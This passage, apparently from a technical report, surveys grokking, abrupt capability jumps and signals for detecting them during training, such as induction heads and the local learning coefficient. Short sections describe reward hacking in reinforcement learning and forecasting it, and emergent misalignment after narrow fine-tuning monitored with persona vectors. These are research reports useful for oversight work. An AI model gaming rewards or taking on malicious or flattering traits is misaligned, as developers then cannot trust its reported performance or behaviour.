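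Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on one-layer transformers, mainly with addition modulo 113. They first trained networks on random answers, which could only be memorised, and compared them with networks that had fully generalised. As predicted, the memorising networks needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence as the dataset grew, and the generalising networks did not.

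The second prediction was that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it trains further on a small enough part of its old data, a new phenomenon called "ungrokking". This happened in the experiments, with final test accuracy falling from strong to near zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes. The third prediction was that the strength of weight decay should not affect where this collapse happens, and the curves for different strengths almost coincided. These two results are the best evidence for the theory because it predicted both the collapse and roughly the dataset size at which it would happen.

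The fourth was "semi-grokking", a late rise to moderate accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. At least six of 200 runs (ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes) clearly ended this way, and Varma and colleagues show one that reached 83 percent accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the theory, which allowed semi-grokking but did not require it.

The account depends on weight decay, but the network in Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without it. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or another technique that discourages overfitting. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favors efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does. That would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*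 (2026) concludes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation, and describes a training method that removes most of the delay without explicitly limiting the size of the parameters.

Network size also affects grokking, as Song and Ye (2026) found in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* by training small transformers on modular division. They estimated that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Memorising half of the division table modulo 113 takes about 43,000 bits, so a network needs about 55,000 parameters to do it. Somewhat larger networks still generalised without delay, so having enough capacity to memorise the data was not sufficient for grokking.

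Song and Ye explain this by the speed of memorisation. They measured how long networks took to fit random answers, and found that

memorising time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f) epochs,

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. At f = 0.5 this gives about 3,100 epochs, and at f = 0.1 only 37. Larger networks therefore memorise much faster, while the time they need to generalise falls less steeply. Consistent grokking, with a delay in all ten seeds, began at sizes that tracked the point where memorising became the faster of the two, though with a systematic offset. The fitted curves also implied that for primes above about 168, which give larger tables, no network size would grok consistently. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried did.

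### Measures found with hindsight

Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies in the finished network and then went back to earlier checkpoints, so the restricted loss at epoch 5,000 uses information from the end of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the usual procedure for progress measures. Calculating the excluded loss for all 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest partly avoids this reliance on later information, but it still requires knowing that the network works with frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

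Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, shows how much such a measure depends on knowing what to look for. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of a fixed base, because g^i × g^j = g^(i+j). A network can therefore multiply by the circle method if it works with the exponents. Sivasankar trained 60 transformers on multiplication and measured how many hidden units shared the same frequency. This agreement passed a fixed threshold before the jump in test accuracy in 55 of the 60 networks when the answers were listed in order of their exponents, but in only 12 when the same activations were listed in numerical order.

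Changing before the jump doesn't show that a measure has detected the circuit, because memorisation also comes before the jump. In all 179 runs that grokked, including some on other operations, the networks memorised their training data before they generalised, and on average they did so even before their units came to agree. The time at which the units came to agree was only weakly correlated with the time of grokking (rank correlation 0.18). Sivasankar has withdrawn an earlier version's claims that this agreement causes grokking and predicts when the circuit forms. The same caution applies to *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), which looks for a warning in the curvature of the loss instead of in a known algorithm.

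Intervening in training gives stronger evidence. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to take a list of numbers, copy the first, and then add each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For 5, 9, 14 the answer is 5, 14, 6. Every training step used new examples, yet the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped abruptly. Attention determines how much each position in a transformer draws on the others, and the share of attention on the correct positions began to rise before the drop. Multiplying the attention on those positions by ten from the start sped up learning, while cutting it to a half or a fifth made the plateau last much longer. Slow learning of attention therefore helps cause the plateau, although measuring that share, too, requires knowing the correct positions in advance.

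Measurements taken during the jump can also be misleading. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, estimated how many independent directions a network uses to represent its input numbers. At the moment of grokking, this figure was typically three to five times its final value, and it took at least 10,000 more steps to settle. Two settings had similar values at grokking, about 46 and 48, but ended at about 42 and 12 respectively. The one that ended at 42 had generalised only partially.

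### Hundreds of random seeds

The grokking experiments show jumps during training, whereas Zhao and colleagues studied jumps as model size increases. They trained enough networks at each size to see the whole range of outcomes. In one task, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds per size. In another, they trained transformers to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds per size.

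At many network sizes, networks that differed only in their random seeds either added the longer numbers well or failed, with few in between. As the networks got larger, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size.

If the chance of success is 40 percent at one network size and 60 percent at the next, the most common outcome switches from failure to success, though the chance has risen by only 20 percentage points. With one run per size, a graph may show the jump at either size or at a later one.

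The results still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any single token, a measure that changes continuously with the network's probabilities. The split was therefore not a product of exact-match scoring.

One change with size was abrupt even when all the seeds were included. No network with fewer than three layers could add the longer numbers, nor, when the researchers varied width instead, could any with fewer than two attention heads per layer. At those sizes, a group of successful runs appeared, well separated from the rest. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so plotting one run per size would usually overestimate the threshold.

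On the counting task, by contrast, average performance fell over some range of widths as networks got wider, because fewer of them succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving. A similar effect may explain some of the benchmark scores that fall and then recover with scale.

Zhao and colleagues avoided training each language model from scratch by starting with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter version to random values, using 80 different seeds, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs scored near 0. At 10 percent, one group of runs stayed near 0 and another scored 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around or above 25 percent. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached this level with only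 10 percent MMLU questions in the mixture.

Random guessing on MMLU scores 25 percent, so the runs near 0 had failed to answer in the required format. The jump came mainly from following the format, with some recovery of knowledge. The runs also shared most of their starting parameters, so fully independent runs might vary more or less.

In the last task, networks of three to six layers learned from scratch to turn statements into questions. "The dog that can't swim can bark" should become "Can the dog that can't swim bark?", but a network that always moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Can't the dog that swim can bark?" Both rules fitted the training questions, but only the correct one fitted the test questions. In one mixture of training sentences, with 80 seeds, three-layer networks clustered around 70 percent. The greater capacity of six-layer networks made them more consistent,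 but not always correct. Most scored 100 percent, while some scored 0 because they had learned the wrong rule.

### Transitions in small language models

Researchers have also looked for abrupt changes in small networks trained on ordinary text. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to generate Shakespeare-style text one character at a time. Early in training, its output changed from fragments to recognisable words at a distinct point, with no obvious change in the loss. The evidence is modest because it comes from one small model. Exact-match scoring may also account for part of the change, since a word counts as correct only if every letter is right.

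*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares the predictions of Pythia models that differ only in their seeds. As their loss fell throughout training, the models' predictions quickly became more alike, then sharply less alike between steps 256 and 2,000, then slowly more alike again. The smallest models ended about as different from each other as they had begun, so models can reach different solutions even when their losses improve steadily.

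Gopalani and Hu found two signs of their plateau early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, another open model family. The models repeated tokens, and their internal representations of different tokens became nearly parallel. These findings make the small experiments more relevant to language models, but they do not show that any particular ability then appeared suddenly.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studies how transformers answer questions that combine two facts, such as who the mother of a book's author is. To answer, a model must first identify the author. The paper reports that transformers retrieved this intermediate answer in the same way whether or not they had grokked. Later training gradually connected more of the memorised facts to a circuit that already existed. A late rise in test accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has learned a new way of reasoning.

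### From toy tasks to frontier models

Dramatic grokking may be uncommon in frontier models. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but it was weaker than in arithmetic and needed a slightly non-standard set-up. Grokking also depends on a limited training set. In the experiments on modular arithmetic, the delay shrank or disappeared when data was plentiful, and language models see much of their pretraining text only once or a few times. A long delay is more plausible in later training stages, which can reuse smaller sets of problems many times, but none of these experiments tests that.

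Abrupt learning on fresh data is more relevant to pretraining, but it may not show up in a large model's scores if the test combines many skills. Varma and colleagues note that their sharp transition requires a gap between inefficient circuits that are learned quickly and efficient ones that are learned slowly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for skills such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they probably develop at different speeds. Scores on a test that uses many of them would then rise gradually, while an ability that depends on one late circuit could still jump.

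Progress measures are harder to carry over to large models. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain how one layer performs one task, and they are unsure whether the approach will scale. They think it more plausible that researchers will understand a mechanism in small models and then track parts of it in larger ones. Olsson and colleagues did this in medium-sized language models for the mechanism that uses earlier text. But this method can't warn of an ability that no small model has, because there is no small circuit to study.

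In experiments with many seeds, Zhao and colleagues found that success became more reliable in most tasks as networks grew beyond the minimum capacity. If the same holds for frontier models, chance matters most for abilities that a model is only just large enough to learn, which are often the new abilities that safety testers are looking for.

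## Measurements taken while a model trains

Developers usually train a large language model only once, so researchers can't repeat its training hundreds of times as they do with small networks. But developers save checkpoints, and researchers can search these for abrupt changes afterward. A developer who wants a warning has to look for these changes during training, before the later checkpoints exist.

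### Induction heads

The best-studied abrupt change in language models is the early improvement in using previous text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked it to a specific mechanism. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which copy information from some positions in the text to others. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If token A came before token B earlier in the text and A now appears again, it raises the probability of B. This takes two heads in different layers:

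1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds to each position a record of the token just before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, uses these records to find the position just after the earlier A. That position holds B, and the head makes B more likely as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues tested every head on repeated sequences of random tokens. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The jump described earlier happened between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The difference in loss was less than 0.15 nats before the jump, and induction heads formed during it. Overall loss also fell faster for a short time during the jump, making a small bump in the loss curve. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads,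 showed neither the bump nor the large improvement in in-context learning.

The change made some predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". After the change, models were worse at predicting "Potter" there because they gave more probability to another "Dursley".

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer so that each head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because it comes from only 15 points in training and includes no removal experiments on the full-scale models. Something else that develops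 at the same time, such as a general ability to combine layers, could explain both changes.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that a sudden drop in loss coincided with the formation of induction circuits in a controlled task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments in which many heads developed induction behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. A developer who monitored only one head might therefore see no sudden change.

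Live monitoring would also need frequent checkpoints early in training. In a run of GPT-3's length, with a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens, the whole transition would be over before the first checkpoint. A formula for the timing would help, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives one for a simplified transformer and task. In that setting, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. No comparable formula exists for the abilities that safety testers worry about.

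### Syntactic attention in BERT

In the language model BERT, an internal change came before the ability that depends on it. BERT learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They measured it by reading grammatical links off the attention heads and comparing them with the links annotated in newspaper sentences. To test grammatical ability, they used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs with one acceptable sentence in each. The model is right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

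In each of three runs, the loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of this drop, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply afterwards. Both changes also appeared under continuous metrics, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them.

Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically linked words. The table shows average results after 100,000 steps.

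| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal training) | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The lower BLiMP score under a permanent penalty is good evidence that grammatical ability depends partly on syntactic attention. But 67 percent is still well above guessing, so the model must also represent some of the grammar in other ways. Rewarding syntactic attention left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made the loss much worse, and across random seeds the strength of syntactic attention didn't correlate with ability. A developer could therefore use syntactic attention to predict that grammatical ability is about to improve, but not by how much.

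The effect of delaying the structure depended on how long the penalty lasted. While the penalty suppressed syntactic attention, the model learned a different strategy, which caused its own drop in loss at about 6,000 steps. Lifting the penalty well before then slightly improved the model, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. If the penalty lasted long enough, the spike in syntactic attention never occurred. Models were worst on every measure when the researchers lifted the penalty during the other strategy's transition. A developer who reacts to a warning by changing the training method during a transition could therefore damage the model, although the evidence comes from one kind of model and one intervention.

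Factual recall may develop in a similar order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study in which attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before performance improved rapidly. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, when a model learns new facts in further pretraining, the circuit is rough and unstable at first, then its layout stabilizes and training refines it.

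### The local learning coefficient

Researchers have to know what to look for before they can monitor induction heads or syntactic attention. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a more general measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC). The theory covers statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The LLC, its central quantity, measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters around a given checkpoint.

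One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every parameter is a horizontal direction and the checkpoint lies at the bottom of a valley. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the bottom. As ε gets smaller,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (The full formula has an extra logarithmic factor, which equals 1 in simple cases.)

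Suppose a network has two parameters, and changing either one raises the loss in proportion to the square of the change. Then λ = 1, and making ε a hundred times smaller makes the volume a hundred times smaller. Now suppose the loss depends only on the sum of the two parameters, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. Then λ = ½, and the same change in ε makes the volume only ten times smaller. Each direction in which the loss rises as a square adds ½ to λ, and each direction that doesn't affect the loss adds 0. The LLC is therefore a measure of complexity, roughly half the number of parameter directions that affect the loss.

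Researchers can't calculate this volume directly for a large network, so they estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the checkpoint, they repeatedly make small random changes to the parameters, with a preference for changes that keep the loss low, and calculate

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the altered copies − loss of the checkpoint).

Here n is the number of data samples, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the parameters can change in many directions without affecting the loss, the altered copies perform almost as well as the original and the estimate is low.

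In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked this estimate while training a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve briefly levelled off, then used other measurements to identify what changed in each stage.

| Training steps | Main change |
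|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use their positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

So the LLC curve showed when the induction circuit formed, even though calculating it required no information about induction heads. Runs with other random seeds gave similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. During two of its stages, this model kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones, which an ordinary test score would not have shown.

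The method has only identified stages in hindsight. The researchers smoothed the curve before looking for flat points, and during training one can't tell that a curve has levelled off without later measurements. They found no significant change in the last stage of either model. That stage could be a false alarm or a real change that their tests missed, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the language model's last stage as unexplained. Hoogland and colleagues also expect the LLC to show only large-scale changes, so it might not reveal a narrow dangerous skill.

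Other researchers have calculated the LLC separately for single attention heads or particular kinds of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that this revealed a previously unknown circuit that recognises common combinations of tokens. These refined estimates require a lot of computation, and researchers have demonstrated them only on toy models.

### Estimates for larger models

Nobody knows the true local learning coefficient (LLC) of a large transformer, so researchers need another way to check their estimates. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used compression in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, since a solution with a higher LLC is more complex and should be harder to compress. They took checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, rounded every parameter to one of a limited set of values, and found the fewest values they could use without raising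 the loss by more than 0.5. Over a large range of checkpoints, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

The fits exclude checkpoints outside that range. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their LLC estimates depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values. The result supports using the LLC to compare checkpoints of one model, but not to set a fixed alarm threshold.

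*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a more basic problem with the sampling. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the standard settings moved each parameter by several times its typical size, so the altered copies no longer made the same predictions as the checkpoint. Settings strict enough to prevent this produced estimates that reflected only the researchers' starting assumptions.

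They therefore limited the changes to a region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. They studied all 144 components of Pythia-1B (its attention heads and the processing blocks between them) at 154 checkpoints. For comparison, they identified a circuit for matching brackets by removing components and measuring the effect. The steepness of the loss around a component and its importance to the task tended to change at the same times (median correlation 0.51). But most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model. Comparing the steepness around each component with the importance of a typical component gave almost the same correlation, 0.50.

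So this kind of measurement may show that a model is changing without showing which part is responsible. Ji and colleagues also found that the correlation between estimated LLC and importance at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets. Because Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually, their study doesn't test whether the method can warn of a jump.

A related method measures how a model's internal structure responds to small shifts in the data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used it to find 510 interpretable groups of patterns in a 14-million-parameter model, and the groups stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The method might eventually help developers work out what a model has learned once another signal shows that something has changed.

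### Sudden gains late in pretraining and in reinforcement learning

Grokking, the late change from memorising to generalising, is harder to identify in a large model because the training text covers so many subjects. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for it in OLMoE, an open language model, at ten evenly spaced checkpoints, which can date a change only to within about a tenth of the training run. The study measures memorisation on samples of the pretraining text and generalisation on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects. It focuses on examples that the model gets consistently right before training ends. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that general-purpose language models have shown behaviour similar to grokking, but that no study has shown that the numerical results from small networks apply to large-scale pretraining.

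Researchers have seen clearer jumps in reinforcement learning. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter language model, made almost no progress for a long time on a family of programming puzzles, then quickly learned to solve them. Further training eventually made its performance collapse. The same model also improved suddenly at writing code to simulate bouncing balls, and the larger Nemotron-14B improved suddenly on another set of puzzles. These jumps were in the share of training problems that the model solved completely, unlike the original grokking, in which a network has already mastered its training examples before the jump.

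*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for a simplified setting in which a model trains on tasks of several lengths and earns a reward only for a correct final answer. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 70 percent of the time. Only about one attempt in 1,250 then gets every step right, and most rewards may come from lucky guesses, which teach the model little. At 90 percent per step, about one attempt in eight gets every step right, and the rewards usefully guide training.

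All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden on a benchmark. In RL it can also cause the progress to be sudden, because the score determines what the model learns from. In this setting, the model masters tasks of one length before it makes visible progress on the next, so a developer could treat success on shorter tasks as a sign that the model may soon succeed on longer ones.

RL can also produce sudden failures such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn high rewards while the quality of its work falls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2026 method that forecasts reward hacking from measurements taken during training, such as the variety of a model's outputs and how far its behaviour has drifted. The method had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, which means that 82 percent of the time it gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case that led to reward hacking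 than to a randomly chosen case that did not. Guessing would achieve 50 percent.

That accuracy could still produce many false alarms. Suppose a developer sets the alarm so that it catches 78 percent of real cases but also goes off in 30 percent of the others, a plausible trade-off for a score of 0.82. If 50 out of 1,000 intervals between checkpoints lead to reward hacking, the alarm will go off correctly 39 times and falsely 285 times, so only about one alarm in eight will be real.

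### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues, and separately Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch, described the onset of this behaviour as a transition during fine-tuning. It is a capability jump only in a loose sense, because it mainly changes how the model behaves, not what it can do. But it creates the same problem for a developer, who may test a model before the change and release it afterwards.

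*Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes persona vectors, which can be used to watch for this change. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or a tendency to flatter the user. Researchers can find one automatically from a written description of the trait. Movement along the vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the model's behaviour. Before fine-tuning starts, researchers can also measure how strongly the training examples point along the vector and flag data likely to produce the trait. The developer still has to decide in advance which traits to look for.

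### Comparing the signals

Developers can also track the loss on individual examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method called POLCA, which groups examples whose losses change in similar ways during training. It can find concepts that a model learned abruptly even when the overall loss shows nothing unusual. Simple statistics of a model's output can also help detect changes, at least in small models. Hong and Hong detected a model's shift from producing fragments to producing words partly by tracking average word length.

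| Signal | Cost during training | Warning or confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Bump in the overall loss | Almost none, since developers already record the loss | Confirms only very large changes |
| Test of one ability at each checkpoint | One test run per checkpoint | Confirms a change, up to one checkpoint late |
| Losses on individual examples | One pass through a fixed set of texts per checkpoint, plus analysis | Confirms a change and helps identify it |
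| Known internal structure, such as syntactic attention | Low, but finding the structure takes a lot of research | Can give warning, as in BERT |
| Local learning coefficient | Many altered copies of the model per checkpoint | Has only confirmed changes so far |
| RL measurements | Low for quantities that developers already record | Gives some warning of reward hacking |
| Persona vectors | Low once researchers have found the vector | Can give warning before or during fine-tuning |

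Developers can't validate an internal signal once and then rely on it indefinitely. The attention heads that carry out an algorithm can change while the ability stays the same, and a detector built for one checkpoint often works less well on another. Random variation between runs matters too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that abilities generally emerge at similar stages across random seeds, but some runs differ substantially.

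False-alarm rates are mostly unknown because most studies began with a change that researchers already knew about and looked for a signal near it. They didn't count how often the same signal appeared when nothing important followed. The ROC-AUC for reward hacking is a rare measure of predictive accuracy, but the false-alarm rate still depends on the alarm threshold a developer chooses. To measure false-alarm rates, a developer would have to choose the signals and thresholds before a training run, then record every alarm and every jump, including jumps that no alarm preceded.

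## Theories of why smooth loss can hide abrupt skills

Several theories try to explain why a model's average loss falls so regularly, which skills come first, and why some abilities arrive suddenly.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a simple skill, such as continuing a numbered list. They assume that a network either has a given skill or lacks it, that it learns the most widely useful skills first, and that usefulness follows a power law. Number the skills from most to least common. The share of predictions that depend on skill k is then

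p(k) = C × k^−(a+1),

where a is a positive number and C makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that every prediction depends on one skill and costs one extra unit of loss if the model lacks it. After the model has learned n skills, the avoidable loss is the share of predictions that depend on all the others:

p(n+1) + p(n+2) + … ≈ ∫ C × k^−(a+1) dk, from n to infinity, = (C/a) × n^−a.

The total therefore follows a smooth power law even though each skill arrives all at once. With a = 1, C is about 0.61, which gives these values:

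| Skills learned | Share of predictions that depend on the latest skill | Avoidable loss left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61% | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 0.00061 |

The 100th skill matters for about one prediction in 16,000. When a network learns it, the loss on those predictions drops from 1 to 0, but the total avoidable loss falls by only 1 percent.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, doubling a network's parameter count N doubles the number of skills it can hold, and the avoidable loss falls as N^−a. If a network also needs a fixed number of examples to learn any skill, the loss falls more slowly with the amount of training text D, as D^(−a/(a+1)), because rarer skills require more text. When a = 1, for example, the 200th skill is a quarter as common as the 100th, so learning it takes four times as much text. Michaud and colleagues point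 out that, under these assumptions, one could forecast when a skill will arrive by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text.

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks, each representing a separate skill. Each input was a string of 100 random bits and a label identifying the subtask. The network had to work out whether three particular bits, different for each subtask, contained an odd or even number of 1s. Some subtasks were much more common than others, following the power law with a = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. The results matched the theory only approximately. The average loss should have fallen as a power law in training time with an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45 because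 rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected. The researchers had also built the separate skills into the data, so the experiment shows that this mechanism can produce a scaling law, but not that it does so in language.

Michaud and colleagues measured how the loss on individual tokens changed across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, which models acquire at different sizes. This is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because any gradual improvement can be described as a series of small jumps. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run per size.

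Michaud and colleagues also looked for the skills directly. Using the smallest Pythia model, they took 10,000 well-predicted tokens and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways during training. In one group, the tokens continued number sequences. The average loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the size of the k-th largest group should have been proportional to k^−1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, which they consider compatible because the uncertainty is at least 0.2. But that uncertainty is more than twice the 0.083 the test had to recover, so this is weak support. An exponent of 0.083 also means halving the avoidable loss would take over 4,000 times as many skills.

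### The order in which skills arrive

A skill's frequency doesn't fully determine when a network learns it, because some skills build on others. For instance, learning to calculate x^8 is easier for a network that has already learned to square numbers. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) therefore make the learning time proportional to a skill's difficulty divided by its frequency, where the difficulty depends on what the network already knows.

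Suppose skill A has difficulty 10 and helps with 1 percent of examples, while skill B has difficulty 20 and helps with 0.5 percent. A takes 10/0.01 = 1,000 units of time to learn, and B takes 4,000. If the network then learns a component that cuts B's difficulty to 2, B takes only 400 units, less than A. A rare skill can therefore appear soon after the network learns the last component that skill depends on.

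Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 odd-or-even tasks and found that the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical drop on a single task. The network generally learned more common tasks earlier (rank correlation −0.80 between frequency and learning time). In another experiment, each task combined two odd-or-even results, and the answer was 0 only if both were 1. The loss on one task paused at half a bit before falling to zero. Half a bit is the expected loss for a network that has learned only one of the two results, because that result determines the answer when it is 0 but leaves both answers equally likely when it is 1.

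How often each task appeared in the training data also affected the order in which networks learned them. Networks learned a component task first when the combined task was 1.1 times as common, but most learned the combined task first when it was five times as common. A developer who changes the mix of training data may therefore change which abilities appear first, even if the list of abilities stays the same.

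In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether real language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learn skills in a common order. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combinations, such as doing this and then writing the result in capitals. Models from different developers reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks in a similar order (average rank correlation 0.81), mostly reaching it on combinations after their components. The similarity disappeared when Liu and colleagues instead dated each skill by when a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score. The study is good evidence about the order in which models learn skills, but it provides little evidence about abruptness because the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart and answers were scored by exact match.

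Other researchers have built on the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why larger models gain less when unique text is scarce, since rereading the same text doesn't add new rare skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a network design that can express more kinds of computation should scale better. But *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law of skills from the structure of the data and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, so a smooth scaling law is not evidence that networks learn the underlying skills abruptly.

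### Abilities that need several skills

An ability can also arrive suddenly because it requires several skills at once. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, describe this with a simple formula. Suppose a network has a probability p of learning each component in any one training step and never forgets it. The probability that it has all n components after t steps is

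P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.05, an ability with five components develops much later than any one of them:

| Training steps | One component | All five components |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 11% |
| 40 | 87% | 50% |
| 60 | 95% | 79% |

This is the same multiplication that makes exact-match scores rise steeply, applied to skills instead of tokens. The formula also implies that very complex abilities don't appear much later than moderately complex ones. The chance of having all the components reaches 50 percent after 14 steps for one component, 40 steps for five and 84 steps for fifty. A network that keeps learning components could therefore gain many combined abilities within a short time.

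Okawa and colleagues tested this idea on a diffusion model, which generates images. The images varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size, and the training set contained only four of the eight combinations. The model learned these four first, then combinations that differed from them in one respect. Small blue triangles differed from every training example in at least two respects, and the model learned to draw them suddenly, at around the 40th pass through the data. It had produced roughly correct shapes and sizes much earlier, but its triangles had stayed red.

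The score was the product of three probabilities, for the right shape, colour and size. An average of the three rose more smoothly, but it is misleading because a model that always draws small red triangles would score 67 percent when asked for small blue ones. Okawa and colleagues found a partly similar order in photographs of faces and attribute the exceptions to imbalances in the data. These results support the idea that a component learned late can hold back a combined ability, but not the formula's assumption that components are independent and equally hard to learn.

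In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) apply composition to text. They assume that understanding any passage requires a random set of skills, and that a model's mistakes in understanding rise and fall with its excess loss, the part above the unavoidable minimum. A small percentage drop in total loss can be a large percentage drop in excess loss. In the earlier example using Hoffmann's scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced the total loss by 9 percent, from 2.04 to 1.86, but halved the excess loss above the minimum of 1.69.

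Their main result follows from joining passages together:

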